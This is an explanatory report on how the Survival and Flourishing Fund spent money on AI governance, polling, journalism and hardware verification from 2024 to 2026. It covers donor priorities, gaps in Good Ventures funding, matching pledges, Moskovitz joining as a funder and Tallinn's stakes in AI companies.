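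The Center for AI Policy was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety standards. Its main product by late 2024 was a model bill. Mowshowitz thought the bill very well written, but objected that it would have covered models trained with too little computing power. He liked having a text ready because Congress might act in a hurry after a disaster. A model bill is hard to judge because it may have no effect for years and then matter a great deal. In *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), the group accused Newsom of putting corporate interests ahead of public safety.

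SFF's recipients disagreed about SB 1047. Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, opposed the bill at first and, as Mowshowitz read him, became neutral after it was revised. The foundation generally favours innovation and deregulation. Mowshowitz disagreed with much of Hammond's writing but highly recommended the foundation, because it agreed with him on governing access to computing power and could talk to Republicans in their own terms. He also had private reasons for thinking it effective, which other donors cannot check.

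### Advice to governments

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks from AI and biology. Britain had shown some willingness to focus its AI regulation on the most advanced models, which is roughly what the centre wanted, but Mowshowitz could not tell how much the centre had contributed to that shift. He relied on endorsements, including one from Logan Graham, a former special adviser to the prime minister, and on praise from a trusted contact with experience in the British government. Endorsements from insiders may be the best available evidence for a think tank that works in private, but they are not enough to distinguish its influence from that of others giving similar advice.

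The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, conferences that bring together scientists from China and other countries. Mowshowitz considered them successful and well worth their cost, but wished he understood what makes such a meeting matter. The meetings may build trust that governments draw on years later, or they may change nothing. Here too, outsiders would struggle for a long time to tell which had happened.

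Several smaller recipients also tried to influence governments or prepare people for decisions about AI. The table lists their aims in 2024 and what Mowshowitz knew or thought about them then.

| Group | Aim in 2024 | Mowshowitz's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | AI standards and policy | Credible sources said it helped make the EU's AI Act address advanced general-purpose AI |
| SaferAI | Specifications for safe AI, and EU policy | Had influence during negotiations on the AI Act |
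| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | Faster writing of AI safety standards | Official bodies had adopted some of its work |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Papers for government officials, and meetings with them | Good connections, including with Republicans, but less certain impact |
| Simon Institute | International cooperation, largely through the United Nations | Hard to tell useful diplomacy from talk |
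| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Lawsuits over catastrophic risks and defence of whistleblowers | A good and unusual idea, but he felt unqualified to vet the team |
| Technology Strategy Roleplay | A scenario game for decision makers, *Intelligence Rising* | Excellent reports from players, though he had not played it |

The European entries describe the strongest results, because people can inspect the text of a law or a standard. Those results all came before the 2024 grants, so they are reasons for making the grants rather than effects of them.

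### Polls, forecasts and journalism

The AI Policy Institute commissions polls on what Americans think about AI. Mowshowitz had worried that the wording of some early polls was slanted, which is always a risk when the pollster wants a particular answer, but he found the later ones reasonably close to neutral. He also accepted a second criticism, that most people hold their opinions about AI weakly and the polls may mainly record a general dislike of the technology. He still thought somebody had to produce the numbers, if only to rebut claims that the public opposed regulation. Campaigners did use polling, as when the Center for AI Policy said in its statement on the veto of SB 1047 that 77% of Californians supported the bill.

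The AI Futures Project planned to work on forecasting, governance research and policy engagement, in that order. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and, as far as Mowshowitz could tell, given up most of his net worth to keep the right to criticise the company. Mowshowitz wanted to reward that as well as pay for new work. In 2025 the project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. SFF's grant helped support the people who wrote it, and Palisade arranged test audiences for the drafts. A video about the scenario by another organisation, 80,000 Hours, later passed 10 million views, far more than Palisade's own videos have reached.

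The Tarbell Fellowship supports journalists who cover AI, so donor influence is a more sensitive issue for it than for an openly partisan lobby group. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. It said this spending created a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. SFF's grants to policy groups fit that description well. General support leaves a newsroom or think tank free to reach its own conclusions, and Hammond's early opposition to SB 1047 suggests that recipients sometimes do. But a donor can still shape the debate by choosing whom to fund, even without giving any instructions.

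## How the grants fit the fund's strategy, 2024 to 2026

### What Tallinn wanted to pay for

For each round, Tallinn supplies a list of his funding priorities. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide to donors in the field, divides them into restrictive and constructive priorities. The restrictive ones are certification of data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. The constructive ones are AI that assists human intelligence, healthcare technology, "positive moralities", safety specifications and controls built into hardware. Tallinn said in an online discussion in 2025 that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, so the Recommenders of 2024 probably worked from much the same list.

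Governments would have to enforce nearly everything in the restrictive half of the list, so Tallinn has an obvious reason to fund policy groups. Journalism, forecasting and demonstrations of AI capabilities are not on the list, so the case for funding them has to be indirect. They could make legislators or their voters worry about the AI industry, and legislators are unlikely to put a speed limit on it otherwise.

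A critic in the same discussion told Tallinn that the restrictive half was too weak. He argued that AI companies could go along with certificates and speed limits for as long as it suited them, and that supposedly independent boards and committees had repeatedly failed to restrain them. He preferred funding coalitions that fight the construction of particular data centres. Tallinn passed the criticism to the people drafting the update. The critic seems right about committees, but a company that loses a local planning fight over one data centre can usually build elsewhere.

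According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's list of priorities guides the Recommenders, but they are free to support other work and sometimes will. The 2024 grant for Balsa, whose main project concerned a shipping law, is a clear example. The grant for the Foundation for American Innovation is a milder example, since the group generally favours deregulation. Tallinn still sets the Recommenders' budgets and can make grants they did not recommend.

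### The rest of the $51 million

Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported $51 million in grants for 2024, plus $2 million for administration and software. 2024 was the last year of a five-year pledge that he tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For that year, he had to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million.

The main SFF round, at an expected $19.9 million, made up about two-fifths of his giving. The Initiative Committee's $16.6 million and his $2.7 million for the hardware round bring the total to about $39 million, leaving roughly $12 million for everything else. Main-round grants to the 35 governance and communication groups made up less than a fifth of his giving that year.

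The hardware round paid for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, which are mechanisms in or around AI chips. They would let outsiders verify how the chips are used, or make the chips comply with agreed rules automatically, without exposing private data. Two countries that agree to limit AI training have little reason to trust each other unless they can check compliance, which flexHEGs might let them do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) gives the total as $4.1 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, added $1 million to Tallinn's money, and the donor Blake Borgeson added $400,000.

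Tallinn's entire share went to three companies (Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec), while the institute's share went to universities and nonprofits. The Initiative Committee gave another $200,000 for flexHEG prototypes. These sums are small compared with the money for advocacy, but the two kinds of work depend on each other. A treaty on AI may be unenforceable without something like a flexHEG, and chip makers have little reason to install one unless a law or treaty requires it.

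### The gap in other funding

Benjamin Todd, one of the Main Track's Recommenders, thought the round had unusually good funding opportunities because a much larger donor, Good Ventures, had stopped funding several areas. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that it had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. It had also stopped funding the rationality community (the circle around the site LessWrong), outreach to high schools, and work on questions such as whether digital minds can have experiences.

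Todd's second list covered work that Good Ventures was not funding or not fully funding. It included many think tanks outside the United States, which did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He guessed that groups in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He also estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round, meaning they had to do that many times as much good per dollar as a typical group to get funded. These figures are one Recommender's estimates, and he published no calculation behind them.

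Staff at Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, described narrower limits. One of them wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but that the boundaries were fuzzy and might move. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. Millions of dollars were available for it, but in this account promising right-of-centre projects were scarce, even after years of looking for them. A critic replied that other donors turned down most of the projects Open Philanthropy recommended, and that people do not start organisations when they expect to be refused funding. If so, the limits could have caused the shortage of projects. Neither side published figures that would settle the question.

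Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grants. This is compatible with Todd's account, because a small part of a very large budget can be most of the money in a niche. In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed this decision and became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, as well as work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy said the change would make little practical difference because it was already directing more money from other donors.

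Todd's explanation fits about half of the 2024 governance money. The Foundation for American Innovation, the only sizeable recipient that clearly leans Republican, received $518,000. About a dozen of the 35 governance groups work mainly from outside the United States, and they received about $2.7 million. The CAIS Action Fund, which according to Todd had no money from Open Philanthropy, received $1.6 million. Half is probably an overestimate, because some of the foreign groups may also have had Good Ventures money.

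Palisade does not fit, since Open Philanthropy had recommended almost three times as much for it as SFF did. Another of Todd's arguments applies better to Palisade. He thought it unhealthy for groups to get as much as 80% of their funding from one donor, and saw value in a second donor even when the first was willing to pay.

He also presented SFF's decision to exceed its 2024 forecast as a response to these opportunities. He may be right, but SFF's forecasts are a poor baseline. Going by the totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every round from the second half of 2022 to the end of 2024 exceeded SFF's estimate. The two rounds of 2023 came to $42 million, including $9.6 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised. Even without the Lightspeed money, the 2023 total was well above that of 2024's main round.

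### Larger rounds, a smaller share for policy

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million, against a forecast of $10–20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside count of 89 recipients, put 86% of the money into AI and 7% into biosecurity. The 2026 Main Round was nearly twice as large again. Sorting the recipients of both rounds in roughly the same way as for 2024 gives these figures:

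| Round | Forecast | Total | Governance and communication groups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.0 million | $9.5 million | 50% |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.3 million | about $16 million | 47% |
| 2026 Main Round | $14–28 million | $63.6 million | about $19 million | 30% |

The later shares could move by several points depending on which groups are counted. The 2025 figure leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI safety organisation that now puts much of its effort into warning the public. Adding its $1.6 million would raise the share to 52%. The 2026 drop is too big to be explained this way. SFF spent more on policy than ever that year, but its other grants grew much faster.

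Awards to the largest governance grantees of 2024 did not grow as the rounds grew. The next table shows these awards in thousands of dollars, including conditional money. A dash means SFF lists no grant, possibly because the group did not apply.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | 1,621 | 772 | – |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 1,083 | 565 | 1,082 |
| Palisade Research | 586 | 1,133 | 1,842 |
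| Safe AI Forum | 580 | – | – |
| Tarbell | 520 | 783 | 807 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 518 | 777 | 1,039 |
| AI Futures Project | 505 | 2,035 | 1,305 |
| Global Shield | 424 | – | – |
| Simon Institute | 364 | 400 | 281 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | 326 | – | – |
| Center for AI Policy | 288 | – | – |
| All eleven | 6,815 | 6,465 | 6,356 |

Some of this is to be expected, because these groups were selected for receiving the largest grants in a single year. But their later funding varied widely. Palisade's award tripled in two years, while five of the eleven groups had dropped off the list by 2025 or 2026.

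In 2025 the money went to other policy groups. The AI Policy Institute received $1,635,000, up from $142,000, and the Technology and Security Policy Center at the research organisation RAND received $1,022,000. Funding for Encode, formerly Encode Justice, rose from $50,000 to $516,000, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track. That track also gave Palisade $441,000, after giving it nothing the year before. Freedom Track grants totalled $14 million in 2025, against a planned $2 million to $4 million, presumably because Tallinn liked what the track's three Recommenders proposed. The total came to about $4.7 million per Recommender, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track.

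### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF made $9.7 million of its recommendations conditional on money from other donors. Tallinn called these matching pledges an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Matching was optional, but groups that chose it got a boost in the S-Process, which gave them credit for the outside money they would have to raise.

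Each group chose its own deadline and its own matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. Tallinn matches outside donations at that rate, up to the amount he pledged. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of $0.25 on a pledge of $696,000, so it needed almost $2.8 million from other donors to claim the full amount. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of $3 on a pledge of $270,000, so it needed $90,000.

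Palisade took nearly all of its 2025 award as a matching pledge. SFF's running list shows $10,000 outright and a pledge to match up to $1,123,000 in donations one to one. The 2025 announcement puts the pledge at $928,000 because it counts separately an early Speculation Grant of $205,000, of which $195,000 was also conditional. To get the full $1,133,000 from Tallinn, Palisade had to raise at least $1,123,000 by March 31, 2026. If it raised $500,000, it would get $510,000 and lose its claim to the other $623,000. It had to raise $576,000 to receive as much from Tallinn as it had received unconditionally in 2024.

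This mattered because Palisade was short of money. *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025) told donors in December 2025 that Palisade had enough for about seven months. Meeting the full match would keep it running through 2026 and pay for two to four more research engineers and two or three people to work on communication. A Palisade Research donation page had taken in $52,667 by May 2026, but donors could give in other ways, and Palisade has not published how much of the pledge it claimed.

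A matching pledge makes a bad fundraising year worse, since under a one-to-one match a group loses two dollars for every dollar it fails to raise. This affects small groups most. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had a pledge of $26,000 and had to raise at least $10,000 to unlock any of it. It said the full match would fund its team for seven months. Pledges favour groups that already have supporters with money, and may be hardest on policy groups that are new or foreign, the kind Todd worried about.

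The benefit to the field is less clear. The pledge has worked as Tallinn hoped if a match persuades someone to give money they would otherwise have spent on something else. If it persuades a regular donor to switch from another AI safety group, Palisade gains and that group loses. SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which pointed other donors to worthwhile grants without putting any recipient's money at risk.

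### Moskovitz joins in 2026

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20–40 million. This included $14–28 million for the Main Round, which kept the same three tracks, and $2–4 million for each of three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". SFF wanted the new rounds to reach causes it had rarely supported, though it linked each of them to AI. It argued, for instance, that the way people treat animals now may shape how AI systems later treat all sentient life, and that enhancing human intelligence could help people keep pace with machines. SFF expected to announce the results of these rounds by the end of November and had listed none by mid-November.

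The Main Round came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its forecast, because a second Funder, Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures, took part. The grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, of which $9 million was in matching pledges. Tallinn's part was about the same as in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

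Some of Moskovitz's money went to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He awarded the Foundation for American Innovation $785,000, and Tallinn awarded it $254,000. Moskovitz's largest grant in the round was $3 million to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. He awarded Palisade $1,360,000 and Tallinn awarded it $482,000, this time with no matching condition. Moskovitz awarded only $3,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and nothing to Tarbell or the AI Futures Project. The gap that Todd described in 2024 had therefore narrowed considerably for at least two of his examples, but any group that depended on both Funders now depended on two people who had agreed to share one process.

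The two donors are also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the new fund uses the S-Process but aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year. By the bulletin's estimates, SFF provided $35 million for AI safety in 2025, much less than the $400 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

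Tallinn has also started to pay for restraint inside the AI companies. Survival and Flourishing Corp is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting the leading companies to inspect one another's security before they release new models. Tallinn will contribute $5 million, and another $5 million if other donors contribute $10 million.

### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn invests in the industry that many of his grantees want to restrain. He and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first major funding round. Critics say their investments helped a new competitor get started, gave it the approval of people known for worrying about AI, and made it harder for the two men to criticise the company publicly. Another person in the field turned down the chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly to avoid biasing his judgement.

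Tallinn accepted that the criticism is fair if one judges his investing as a general policy for people like him. He described the policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on making it safe, and he gave three reasons for it. First, well-known founders have no trouble finding money, so Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists. Second, his giving grows with his wealth. Third, safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should be worth most.

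The first reason is plausible with regard to the money, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about approval. Tallinn conceded that having investors who shared Anthropic's concerns may have helped the company recruit its early staff. He also admitted that the third reason has a practical weakness because shares in a private company are hard to sell. If dangerous AI arrives very soon, the money may come too late to spend.

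There is little sign that the investments have made his grants gentler on the industry. In 2026 he provided $1,017,000 and Moskovitz $480,000 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. If the campaign succeeded, the value of their shares would presumably fall sharply.
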